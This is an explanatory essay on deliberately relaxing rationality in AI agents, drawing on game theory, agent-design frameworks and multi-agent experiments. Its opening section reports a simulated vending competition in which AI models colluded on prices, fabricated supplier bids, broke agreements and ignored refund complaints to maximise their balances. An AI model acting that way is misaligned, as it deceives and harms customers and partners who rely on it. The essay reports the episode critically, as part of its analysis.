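# Deliberately relaxing rationality in socially intelligent agents

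## Rational agents and social intelligence

In economics and artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a person, program or machine that chooses whichever action best serves its goal, given what it knows. Engineers have mostly treated this as the ideal. Some designers deliberately relax this standard when an agent has to deal with people or other agents, because an agent that always takes the best action for itself can be a poor partner.

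Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, lets language models run vending machines for a simulated year without human supervision. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models managed competing machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, among other things, it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier run in which each model had one simple instruction,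 to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year.

Under that instruction, keeping a promise or paying a refund matters only for its effect on the balance. A refund lowers the balance, and so does honouring a price floor whenever undercutting it would sell more. The case is limited as evidence because it comes from a simulation, through press accounts, and because a language model told to maximise something does not literally calculate the best action at every step. Customers also had good reason to want the price-fixing deals broken, so an agent that breaks its agreements does not always harm everyone. But a supplier, customer or rival who relied on this agent's word would have lost by it.

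### Agents and two kinds of rationality

An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. Each piece of information it receives is a percept: an email, a stock count, a camera image. An action is anything it can do in response, such as changing a price. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the agent's goal better. Since actions seldom have certain outcomes, the agent needs an average. The expected utility of an action *a* is the utility of each outcome *s* that might follow, weighted by its probability:

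EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *K*) × U(*s*)

Here *K* stands for everything the agent knows, including its percepts so far. Instrumental rationality means choosing the action with the highest expected utility given *K*.

Suppose a vending agent whose utility is money owes $2 to a customer who has complained. Paying costs $2 for certain. Ignoring the complaint costs nothing unless the customer escalates it, in which case the agent loses $10. If the agent estimates a 10 per cent chance of escalation, ignoring the complaint has an expected cost of $1, so an instrumentally rational agent ignores it. At 30 per cent, the expected cost is $3, so the agent pays. The debt itself doesn't affect the calculation unless the designer includes it in the utility function.

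Economists often use "rational" in a narrower sense. *A Formal Framework for Designing Boundedly Rational Agents*, by Brännström, Kampik and colleagues, follows Herbert Gintis in separating instrumental rationality from formal (economic) rationality, which means choosing consistently, so that the choices reveal one stable preference order. In the paper's test, an agent that picks one option from a set shows that it prefers this option to the rest. If it is then given new options, it may switch to one of them, but if it picks from the old set again, it must pick the same option as before, provided its knowledge has not changed. For example, a robot that chose the left corridor over the right one may take a staircase when one opens, but it fails the test if it takes the right corridor instead.

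An agent can have consistent preferences and still be useless. If an agent meant to make money always picks the action that loses the most, its preferences are stable, but it is about as far from instrumentally rational as it can be. This distinction matters to designers because weakening one kind of rationality need not weaken the other. An agent that keeps every promise, and maximises profit only among the remaining actions, will sometimes forgo money but still choose consistently. An agent that always takes its second-best option is neither instrumentally rational nor consistent. If a new best option is added, it switches from the old second-best option to the old best, even though both were available before.

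Brännström and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational when its designer has deliberately and systematically relaxed its rationality. From here on, a relaxation means a specified departure from instrumental rationality that the designer deliberately builds in. An agent's rational baseline is the same agent with that departure switched off.

### Five games

Most arguments for relaxing rationality, and many of the experiments, use a few simple games. A game here is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' moves as well as the player's own.

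*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players start with 100 points each. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the points or give them to the other player, who then receives double. Giving counts as cooperation and keeping as defection.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 300 points to each, and clearing the road takes 200 points' worth of effort, which they split if both shovel. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, for 200 points each, while either can catch a hare alone for 100. The table gives one player's payoffs. The games are symmetric, so swapping the moves gives the other player's payoffs. The snowdrift and stag hunt numbers are illustrative and use the same scale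 as the prisoner's dilemma.

| Own move, other's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Defect, defect | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 100 points more by keeping than by giving, whatever the other player does. Mutual keeping is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Yet both players would have 200 points instead of 100 if both gave. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off, so mutual giving is Pareto efficient and mutual keeping is not. Pareto efficient outcomes can still be unfair. If one player gives and ends with nothing while the other keeps and ends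 with 300, the outcome is efficient because every alternative leaves the second player with less.

A promise to give would help both players here if they could believe it. But an instrumentally rational agent that cares only about its points, and plays only once, cannot make such a promise credible, because when it has to choose, it still gets 100 more points by keeping than by giving.

In snowdrift and the stag hunt, no move is best regardless of what the other player does. In snowdrift, a driver should shovel only if the other will not. Besides the two equilibria in which one driver does all the work, snowdrift has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver shovels with probability one half. Each driver's expected score is then 150 points, and a quarter of the time nobody shovels. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to go for the stag, or for both to go for hares. With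 these payoffs, going for the stag is better only if the other hunter is more than 50 per cent likely to join in, so success depends on how well each hunter can predict the other's choice.

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally among all four, so a contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the contributor. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. If one player keeps their points while the other three contribute, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 100. This game and the prisoner's dilemma are social dilemmas, games in which each player's best choice leaves the group worse off than cooperation would.

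In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wants only points should accept an offer of one point, and a proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer more. A responder who would really reject anything below 40 does better, as long as the proposer knows it. A responder who rejects an offer gives up points, and Li and Shirado count this as a form of punishment that helps to enforce a norm of fair sharing.

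### What counts as social intelligence

Li and Shirado define social intelligence as the ability to "make decisions that optimize outcomes through social exchange and interaction with others". They consider it most necessary in social dilemmas, where individually rational choices lead to a result that suits nobody. In their experiments, models that reason at length before answering generally gave less than models that do not, which they treat as evidence against the reasoning models' social intelligence. They do not equate social intelligence with generosity, though, because free-riders exploit anyone who gives unconditionally.

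Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, make individual rationality part of the definition of social intelligence. They consider two agents that play the same kind of two-player game many times. Their first condition, consistency, requires an agent's average regret to stay below a small tolerance whatever its partner does. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing in a stated alternative way. In one version, the alternative is to repeat the best single action throughout, with the partner's moves unchanged. The second condition, compatibility, requires that when two such agents meet, their payoffs come close to those of a Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium beats for both players. Loftin and colleagues call an agent socially intelligent if it meets both conditions when paired with itself, and they prove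 that such agents exist.

A small game shows why compatibility is required as well as consistency. Two players earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. A pair that has settled on *b* satisfies consistency because neither player has any regret, since neither could have done better against the other's actual moves. The pair fails compatibility because both players would be better off at *a*.

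In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always keep their points satisfy both conditions of the same definition, while two that always give do not, which many readers will find odd. Mutual keeping is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, so there is no better equilibrium to compare it with. The agents that always give fail on consistency because each would have earned 100 more points per round by keeping against a partner who always gave. This calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, so it ignores the likelihood that a partner who stopped receiving would also have stopped giving.

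The two definitions disagree about whether pursuing one's own payoff is a requirement of social intelligence or an obstacle to it. The difference is large for an agent that deliberately forgoes payoff. Li and Shirado's wording allows such an agent to count as socially intelligent if its sacrifice leads to better results between the players. Loftin and colleagues allow this only if the sacrifice stays within the tolerance. Loftin and colleagues do not claim to cover the whole psychological concept, and their definition is easier to test because it specifies in advance what an agent must achieve and against whom.

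Psychologists have usually meant something broader than either by "social intelligence". *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review, traces a split between understanding other people and acting effectively among them, and finds the notion still fragmented in AI research. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) treats social intelligence as something laypeople perceive in an agent. Users may credit an agent with social skills even when it does poorly on scientific tests of those skills, so a favourable impression is weak evidence of skill, though it may still determine whether people use the agent.

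### What a designer weighs

A designer who relaxes an agent's rationality needs to watch three quantities. Goal attainment is how much of its assigned utility the agent achieves. Predictability is how well a particular observer can forecast the agent's actions. The designer has to name the observer, because a habit that helps a partner plan may help an opponent just as much. Social acceptability is how willing people are to work with, rely on and live beside the agent, as shown by their ratings or behaviour.

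An agent can do well on one of these criteria and poorly on another. The vending agent with the record balance did very well on goal attainment. A rival who had learned that it broke agreements whenever doing so was profitable could have predicted its next move quite accurately, but would not have liked it any better. Research on human-aware planning, which Brännström and colleagues review, includes the opposite trade-off. A robot that shares a space with people may choose a slower plan that fits what they are doing, and its designer hopes that people will find it easier to understand and accept.

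### How AI research has used irrational behaviour

In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed work in which apparently irrational behaviour benefits an artificial agent. They compare behaviour with that of an agent that maximises expected utility with every action, a standard also called instrumental rationality. They describe four kinds of departure from this standard and when each can be the best course.

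| Departure | When it can be optimal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | Limited time, knowledge or computing power | A robot catches a ball by watching its angle of gaze instead of calculating the flight path |
| Random behaviour | Learning by exploration; games with a mixed equilibrium | A learning agent sometimes tries an action at random in case it turns out better |
| Not maximising profit | Irrational or hostile opponents | A player picks the strategy whose worst possible result is least bad |
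| Human irrationality | Interaction with people | An agent compares options with one another, as people do, when its information is noisy |

Not all of these are strictly relaxations of rationality. An agent that explores gives up payoff now for knowledge that raises its payoff later, so it may still be maximising over the whole run. In the mixed equilibrium of the snowdrift game, shovelling and waiting have the same expected payoff, so a driver loses nothing by choosing between them at random. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that the habit of comparing options emerged in a learning agent that was maximising its total reward. A method by Goto and colleagues, which they also describe, comes closer to a real relaxation. The agent deliberately takes low-utility actions with a set probability so that a group of learners can escape from a poor Nash equilibrium.

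Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also distinguish behaviour that only looks irrational from behaviour that is. An observer who does not know what an agent is trying to achieve, or assumes the wrong goal, may mistake actions that serve the agent's real goal for errors. A low rating from a human partner therefore does not show that an agent has departed from its rational baseline, and an actual departure may go unnoticed.

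The survey offers less on how people respond to irrational agents. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think that people may feel more at ease with a slightly irrational or unpredictable machine, but may also find it incompetent or untrustworthy. They cite experiments in which people lost trust in algorithms more readily than in other people after seeing mistakes. The favourable evidence they cite comes largely from agents with human-like physical features, and they consider the effect of human-like thinking poorly understood. Research on dealing with irrational agents has focused on opponents, with much less on how to achieve cooperation. They leave 18 questions open, including when irrational behaviour can improve trust, performance or cooperation, and how it affects the system's safety.

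## Relaxed rationality, changed goals and limited resources

An agent that gives away its 100 points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma may do so for any of three reasons, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. Its designer may have relaxed its rationality, or may have given it a utility function that counts the other player's points as well as its own. Or the agent may lack the time, memory or information to work out that it would score more by keeping its points.

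Agents that give for different reasons behave differently once the situation changes. Suppose the experimenters stop doubling gifts and pass on only half, so that giving 100 points brings the other player 50. An agent whose utility is the sum of both players' points stops giving, because each gift of 100 points now lowers that sum by 50. An agent that cares only about its own points, but has a built-in rule to give at a first meeting, still gives. An agent that gave because it ran out of time may start keeping its points once it has longer to think.

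The explanation also determines what a designer should compare the agent with. The agent with the built-in rule should be compared with its rational baseline, which has the same goal. If a designer removes the other player's points from an agent's utility function, the new agent has a different goal, so its higher score for itself does not show that the original agent failed at anything. For the hurried agent, the comparison requires a faster machine or more time, and the designer may have neither.

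*Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) uses opportunity cost to measure the extra utility that a better available choice would have brought, so the best choice has an opportunity cost of zero. Designers build a relaxed agent to sometimes accept a positive opportunity cost, measured by the goal they assigned it.

### Limited time, memory and information

Doyle credits the economist Herbert Simon with the term "bounded rationality", meaning the rationality that agents can achieve with limited information and computing power. Brännström and colleagues use the same term for deliberately relaxing rationality, so it can describe either agents that lack resources or agents whose rationality is relaxed by choice.

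A shortage of computing resources is unavoidable in practice. According to *Boundedly rational agents*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, an agent with limited computing power cannot evaluate every possible action, so it cannot reach the maximum expected utility except in very simple cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* considers whether rationality can demand what an agent is unable to do, such as checking 1.4 tredecillion pairs of beliefs for consistency. It also distinguishes two senses of "limitation", which can mean a bound on ability, as when young children cannot run a mile in under four minutes, or a failure to meet a standard, as when they are not excellent runners. A relaxed agent is limited in the second sense, because it falls short of the standard of maximising even where its abilities would allow it to do better.

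Kathleen Carley and Allen Newell gave limits a more positive role in *The Nature of the Social Agent* (1994), where they asked what an agent needs to count as social. They arranged agents in a matrix. One dimension is how an agent processes information, ranging from omniscient through rational, boundedly rational and cognitive agents to agents that also have emotions. The other is the agent's situation and the knowledge that goes with it, ranging from a task done alone to a setting with other agents, social structure, social goals and a cultural history. They argued that agents become more social as their processing becomes more limited and their situation richer.

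An agent with little memory and attention has to do things like ask a colleague for news, judge a stranger by reputation or copy a local custom to get by, while an omniscient agent has no need to. These activities are a large part of what people mean by social behaviour. Prietula and Carley (2001), in *Boundedly Rational and Emotional Agents Cooperation, Trust and Rumor*, later used the matrix as a guide to social behaviour in groups.

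This argument is about what makes social behaviour necessary, and it only weakly supports adding limits to an agent that lacks them. Two omniscient players in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to gossip but would still face the dilemma. Making one of them forgetful would give it a reason to ask questions, but might also make it a worse partner.

Computer scientists have a more exact way of describing what a limited agent should do. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), assess the agent's whole program instead of judging its actions one at a time. A program *l*\* is bounded optimal if

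*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*), over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run

where V is the expected utility, by the utility function *U*, of running the program on that machine in environment *E*. The time that the program spends thinking counts against it, because the environment goes on changing meanwhile.

Suppose a firefighting agent can run one of two programs. The first compares every way of allocating the agent's bulldozers and finds a plan that would lose 40 hectares, but another 15 burn while it runs. The second uses a rule of thumb to find a plan that would lose 48 hectares, and only one more burns while it runs. The second program is better for this machine because it loses 49 hectares in total rather than 55, even though its plan is worse. On a machine 20 times faster, the first program would be better.

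Following a simple rule does not always lead to a worse choice, either. Doyle calls a choice implicitly rational when it is the best one even though the agent never compared the alternatives. His example is a traveller who imitates a better-informed companion with the same tastes. An agent is therefore relaxed if the same machine could have run a program that served the goal better and the designer deliberately chose the worse one. Deliberately cutting the reasoning time of an agent that has plenty counts as relaxation in this sense.

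### Changed goals: the firefighting agents

Some designers keep the agent maximising but change what it maximises. In *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, Hogg and Jennings (2001) did this with the economist John Harsanyi's social welfare function, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi showed that social preferences must take this form if both they and every individual's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and if society is indifferent between two alternatives whenever all individuals are.

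The theorem does not by itself fix the weights, and it does not guarantee a fair result, since a weighted sum can be highest when one person has almost everything. An agent using the formula also needs a common scale, because otherwise it could not tell whether its own gain was larger than someone else's loss.

The version in the earlier paper by Hogg and Jennings, *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, gives agent *i* the following value for action *a*:

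W*ᵢ*(*a*) = λ*ᵢ* × u*ᵢ*(*a*) + λ_soc × Σ u′*ₖ*(*a*), summed over every other agent *k*

Here u*ᵢ* is the agent's own utility, and u′*ₖ* is its estimate of another agent's utility, which it cannot observe directly. The two λs are the weights it gives to its own utility and to the others'. The agent chooses the action with the highest W, so it is still a maximiser.

Hogg and Jennings tested the formula in Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires. Six agents called firebosses each protected one region of a park and controlled one, two or three bulldozers. No single fire required more than three. When a fire broke out, a fireboss could fight it with its own bulldozers or ask a colleague to lend it more. Borrowing put the fire out sooner but left the lender less able to fight a fire in its own region. Asking also took time, and the colleague might refuse. Each agent's utility depended on how much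 land it lost.

The table shows the five weightings and an example decision. On average, asking for a bulldozer would save the borrower 10 hectares, and the lender would lose 6. For simplicity, the example leaves out the delay.

| Weighting | Own weight : social weight | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | +10 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | +6 |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | +2 |
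| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | −2 |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | −6 |

These agents are more social than their names imply. The social weight applies to each colleague separately, so a balanced agent's five colleagues together count five times as much as the agent itself. Even under "selfish tendency", the colleagues' combined weight is 1.25, while the agent's own land has a weight of 0.75.

Hogg and Jennings averaged each condition over 12 randomly generated runs, each with two to six fires. They measured individual performance by the land that one sample agent lost, and system performance by the land lost across the whole park. At first, all six agents in a run used the same weighting.

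When each agent had only one bulldozer, selfish agents did badly both individually and for the park. They wasted time asking to borrow bulldozers from equally selfish colleagues, who never lent them. Balanced agents did well individually and did best for the park. Selfless agents did worse for the park than balanced or social-tendency agents because they did not ask for bulldozers that others could have spared, but they still did better than the self-interested types. The differences shrank when agents had more bulldozers.

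Hogg and Jennings were surprised that the social-tendency agents, which generally did well for the park, performed very badly as individuals when bulldozers were scarce. They explain that scarcity makes an extra bulldozer so valuable that these agents ask for one despite their concern for others. Their colleagues refuse because they would lose too much by lending one, and the fire spreads during the delay.

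This explanation does not fit the formula very well. As the table shows, if an agent's estimates stay the same, giving more weight to others makes it less willing to ask, and it should also make colleagues more willing to lend. Balanced agents should therefore have had more of this trouble, but they had less. The park's loss is the sum of the six agents' losses, so if every agent uses the same weighting, that weighting can't be good for the park and bad for the average agent. The sample agent may have had worse luck than its colleagues, or the good result for the park may have come mostly from runs with more bulldozers. Hogg and Jennings call their averages statistically significant but do not name a test.

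With equal weights, W is half the total utility of all six agents, so a balanced agent tries to minimise the loss in the whole park. Hogg and Jennings measured the system by this same loss, which makes the balanced agents' success less surprising. The experiment shows that agents can reduce this loss reasonably well with rough estimates of one another's utilities, but not that equal weights would be best by some other standard.

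When Hogg and Jennings replaced some of the agents with selfish ones, both balanced and selfless agents lost more land, but the selfless agents' results worsened faster. Balanced agents would not hand over a bulldozer that they could use better themselves. A few selfish agents helped an otherwise selfless group, because they asked for the idle bulldozers.

Hogg and Jennings then added a controller that adjusted the agent's social reasoning during a run. It used the number of bulldozers, the weather, the seriousness of the fire and any earlier requests to set the weights and to choose which colleagues the agent should ask and which it should include in the social sum. In the earlier paper, they had proposed that an agent under heavy pressure might give its own utility more weight and consider only some of its colleagues.

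Agents with the controller lost less land than purely selfish or balanced agents at every level of resources, and the park as a whole also lost less. In some conditions, individual agents improved by almost 50 per cent. Some of the gain came from better use of limited time rather than from the changing weights, because the controller also shortened the calculation and steered requests towards likely lenders. A further version learned from past replies which colleagues would lend, and did even better, though a single learner among selfish agents gained little because nobody would lend to it.

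Hogg and Jennings consistently treat the weighted sum as what a socially rational agent maximises. Another designer could use the same code, declare that each fireboss's goal is to protect its own region, and call the social weight a relaxation of rationality. A sceptic may therefore wonder whether the distinction between changing an agent's goal and relaxing its rationality means anything.

### The objection that all behaviour maximises something

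The sceptic's argument has five steps:

1. An agent's behaviour can be written as a policy, a list of what it does in every situation.
2. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 to the listed action in each situation and 0 to every other action.
3. An agent that follows the policy maximises that function.
4. An agent that maximises a utility function is instrumentally rational.
5. Every agent is therefore instrumentally rational, and a "relaxed" agent is just one with an unusual utility function.

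The second step works only if utility may depend on the action and the situation, as well as on what the agent ends up with. The economist Amartya Sen showed why this matters in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but if a second apple is added, the guest takes the first one. No utility function over what the guest eats can fit both choices, because it would have to rank the apple both below and above eating nothing. Economists call this menu-dependent choice, because the ranking of two options depends on what else is on offer.

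A defender of rational choice can answer that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes. Gintis defends the rational-actor model similarly in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009). He argues that the model requires consistent preferences, which may depend on a person's current state and include honesty or concern for others. As evidence that this is more than redescription, he cites experiments by James Andreoni and John Miller in which people divided money at different prices of giving. Most of them chose as if they had a stable utility function that included the other person's payoff, and they gave less when giving was more expensive, much as people do with ordinary purchases.

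This defends a useful theory of human choice. But if a theorist may add any feature of the situation to the description of the outcome, no behaviour can count against the theory. Sen had objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that one can define a person's interests so that every choice serves them.

In the same essay, he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, because your own welfare is at stake. You act from commitment if the knowledge does not make you feel worse but you try to stop the torture because you think it is wrong. Sen defined commitment partly as being willing to choose an act that one expects to be worse for oneself than an available alternative. The firefighting agents resemble Sen's sympathetic person, since other agents' losses enter their utility. An agent that keeps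 a promise at the expense of an unchanged goal is closer to his committed person. Gintis could reply that a committed person simply prefers to do what is right, and that would be hard to disprove by observing how the person acts.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explained how hard in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts. Take the vending agent that owes a customer $2, and suppose it pays although ignoring the complaint would have an expected cost of only $1. At least three extreme explanations fit everything it does:

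- The agent maximises perfectly, and its reward is 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for everything else.
- The agent minimises perfectly, and its reward is the negative of that one.
- The agent has no preferences at all, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such degenerate explanations are about as simple as the simplest explanation available, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. An observer must also assume something about what the agent wants or how it makes mistakes.

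Their result supports the sceptic's second and third steps but undermines the fourth. If the refund shows that the agent perfectly maximises some function, it shows equally well that the agent perfectly minimises another. The existence of a function that fits the behaviour is therefore no evidence of instrumental rationality, because a function constructed afterwards from the actions need not be the agent's goal.

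A designer is better placed than an observer to tell relaxed rationality from changed goals. As Doyle points out, an artificial agent's preferences may come from its design, while people have to infer those of a natural agent. Suppose the designer wrote down in advance that the vending agent's utility is money and added a rule that it must pay valid refunds. When the agent pays $2 to avoid an expected cost of $1, it gives up $1 by the written standard because of a rule that the designer can identify and switch off. The sceptic may still invent a utility function that rewards paying refunds, but that won't change how much money the agent has.

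Hogg and Jennings recommend keeping such parts separate and explicit because designers of complex systems need to see them. They warn that putting all social considerations into one "amorphous" utility function would conceal how and why the agent reasons as it does. A relaxation is also easier to adjust or remove if the designer has kept it separate from the goal.

Writing the goal down does not guarantee that the agent pursues it. Doyle lists several ways an agent's preferences can come to differ from its designer's, including mistakes, faulty implementation and changes the agent makes in response to experience. This is a particular problem for language models, which acquire many of their habits in training. An instruction to maximise a bank balance provides a standard for judging a model's choices, but if the model falls short, its designer has not necessarily relaxed its rationality.

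### Best acts and best rules

Robert Aumann's *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality* (2008) offers a way to explain why a designer who wants an agent to succeed might deliberately give it a rule that loses money. An act-rational agent chooses the best action in each case, while a rule-rational agent follows a rule that does best on the whole, even though the rule gives a poor result in some cases.

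Aumann applies this to the ultimatum game. For a person who wants only money, rejecting an insulting offer from a stranger is not act-rational. But in ordinary life, a habit of refusing insulting offers earns people a reputation that brings better offers, and they carry the habit into the experiment, where it loses them money.

A designer can calculate whether a responder will earn more by accepting every offer or by rejecting any offer below 40 points. Suppose a share *p* of proposers know which rule the responder follows and make the lowest offer it will accept, which is 1 point under the first rule and 40 under the second. The other proposers don't know the rule and always offer 1. The strict responder earns 40*p* points on average and the accepting one earns 1, so the strict rule is better if more than 2.5 per cent of proposers know about it. If the uninformed proposers offer 30 instead,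 the strict responder gives up 30 points each time it meets one, and the strict rule is better only if more than about 43 per cent know.

When strictness improves the agent's results, the designer's choice of rule is instrumentally rational, although some of the agent's acts are not. The agent's rationality is still relaxed, because its goal has not changed and it rejects offers that would bring it closer to that goal. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality can also cover this case if the environment includes other agents that respond to the program. In such an environment, even a machine with unlimited computing power could do better with a rule that sometimes turns down points.

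A critic might ask why the designer doesn't write a better rule, one that rejects low offers except when nobody will find out. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection to moral theories based on rules. He called it "rule worship" to obey a rule when breaking it would do more good. Aumann's answer for people is partly that working out the exceptions takes effort and people get them wrong. But in a computer program, an exception for secret cases may take only a line of code.

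Whether the exception benefits the agent depends on who can detect it. Proposers who can read the program, or learn about it from others, will offer 1 point whenever the exception applies, so the agent loses the larger offers that strictness was meant to secure. If nobody can detect the exception, the agent collects small offers it would otherwise have refused and loses nothing elsewhere. A designer who cares only about points then has no reason to leave it out, unless the agent is likely to misjudge when it is unobserved. David Gauthier and Derek Parfit disagreed about whether an agent that was right to adopt a disposition like strictness also acts rationally when it follows that disposition at a loss.

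## How to specify a relaxation

A designer who wants to switch a relaxation on and off has to specify it separately from the agent's goal. Brännström and colleagues do this by placing one function before an ordinary rational agent to change what it perceives, and another after it to change the action it picks.

Suppose a hospital robot can carry medicine to a ward by the main corridor, the side corridor or the basement. Given everything the robot has perceived, the expected utilities of these routes are 10, 9 and 2, so its rational baseline is to take the main corridor.

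### One function before the choice and one after

The framework starts from a percept sequence *S* = ⟨*P*₀, …, *P*ₜ⟩, which lists in order everything the agent has perceived. The rational agent function *f* returns an action *a* with the highest expected utility given that sequence, written *u*(*a*, *S*):

*f*(*S*) ∈ argmax *u*(*a*, *S*), over all available actions *a*

The relaxed agent is a second function, *g*, built around the first:

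*g*(*S*) = *q*(*f*(*p*(*S*)), *p*(*S*))

The formula works from the inside outwards:

1. The function *p* turns the percept sequence into an altered one, *p*(*S*).
2. The rational function *f* picks the best action for the altered sequence.
3. The function *q* takes that action, together with the altered sequence, and returns the action that the agent performs.

If *p* and *q* change nothing, *g* is the same as *f*, which is the rational baseline.

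Brännström and colleagues first describe a forgetful agent. Its *p* keeps only the last two entries of the percept sequence, and its *q* passes the action on unchanged. Suppose the basement is normally the fastest route, worth 12, but this morning the robot read a notice that the basement lift is out of order. It has since received two camera images, so it no longer has the notice. It heads for the basement expecting 12 and gets 2.

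In their second example, the agent always takes the action with the second-best utility. *p* changes nothing, and *q* removes the action that *f* picked and selects the best remaining one. The robot uses the side corridor and gets 9.

A designer can also combine the two relaxations. The forgetful robot ranks the basement first, at 12, and the main corridor second, at 10. If it then takes its second-best option, it goes by the main corridor, which is actually the best route. One relaxation alone makes the outcome worse by 8 and the other by 1, but together they don't make it worse at all. A designer therefore can't calculate the loss from a combination by adding up the losses from its parts.

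In the formula, *q* also receives only the altered percepts. If *p* has deleted a promise the robot made, *q* has no record of it and can't make the robot keep it. A designer who wants a forgetful agent that honours its promises has to exempt promises from the forgetting.

### What the formula leaves open

The forgetful agent still chooses the best action given what it remembers. If "what the agent knows" means *p*(*S*), it is perfectly rational. It counts as relaxed only when compared with *f*(*S*), the choice it would make with its full record. The designer therefore has to say which record the baseline uses.

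A more serious problem is that the formula excludes almost nothing. If *p* leaves the percepts unchanged, and *q* ignores the rational action and returns the action given by another function *h*, then *g*(*S*) = *h*(*S*), where *h* can be any rule that assigns one action to each percept sequence. Even a robot that always takes the worst route fits the definition. The framework is a notation for describing relaxations, and it can't by itself distinguish mild or useful ones from disastrous ones.

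It needs a measure of distance from the rational baseline. One candidate is the opportunity cost in each situation:

*C*(*S*) = *u*(*f*(*S*), *S*) − *u*(*g*(*S*), *S*)

The designer can average this loss over the situations the agent is likely to meet, or look at the worst one. The designer can also measure the share of situations in which *g* and *f* pick different actions. These measures can rank agents differently. Suppose a forgotten notice matters on one day in 20. The forgetful robot departs from its baseline 5 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 0.4 across all days and a worst loss of 8. The second-best robot departs from its baseline every day, always with a loss of 1. The forgetful robot is closer to the baseline on average, but a hospital that can't tolerate one very late delivery should prefer the second-best robot.

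The second-best rule does not keep the loss constant either. If the side corridor closes, the same *q* sends the robot to the basement, and the loss rises from 1 to 8. If two routes tie for best, the loss is zero.

The framework is also deterministic, since *g* returns one action for each percept sequence. A designer can describe an agent that chooses at random by letting *q* return a probability for each action and working with expected costs. Treating a coin toss as another percept would also work, but it would hide the randomness among the robot's observations.

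Brännström and colleagues propose implementing a relaxation with two modules. One is a conventional rational agent, such as a BDI agent, which holds beliefs about the world, desires it could pursue, and intentions (the plans it has committed to). The other holds the constraints that relax the agent's rationality. An abstraction layer passes information between the modules, so that a designer can combine modules written with different tools.

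In the architecture, the second module may constrain the agent's reasoning steps as well as its percepts and actions, but the mathematical formula has no symbol for reasoning steps and treats *f* as a black box. Brännström and colleagues leave reference implementations and empirical tests of the framework's value to future work.

### Logit choice

Several older decision rules have a number that sets how far the agent departs from maximising. The table shows four of them applied to the robot, with the second-best rule for comparison.

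| Rule | Main (10) | Side (9) | Basement (2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Second-best | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9 |
| Logit, β = 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.02% | 9.73 |
| Satisficing, threshold 8, random search order | 50% | 50% | 0% | 9.5 |
| Quantilizer, top two thirds of a uniform base | 50% | 50% | 0% | 9.5 |
| Anchored, λ = 1, anchor 10%, 80%, 10% | 25.4% | 74.6% | 0.01% | 9.25 |

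Logit choice makes better actions more likely without making the best one certain:

P(*a*) = exp(β*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*b*)), summed over all available actions *b*

Payoff sensitivity, β, sets how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. The odds between two actions depend only on β times the difference in their utilities. At β = 1, the robot takes the main corridor 2.7 times as often as the side corridor, which is one point worse, and about 3,000 times as often as the basement, which is eight points worse. At β = 0, it picks each route equally often, and its expected utility is 7. Expected utility rises to 8.09 at β = 0.1 and 9.99 at β = 5.

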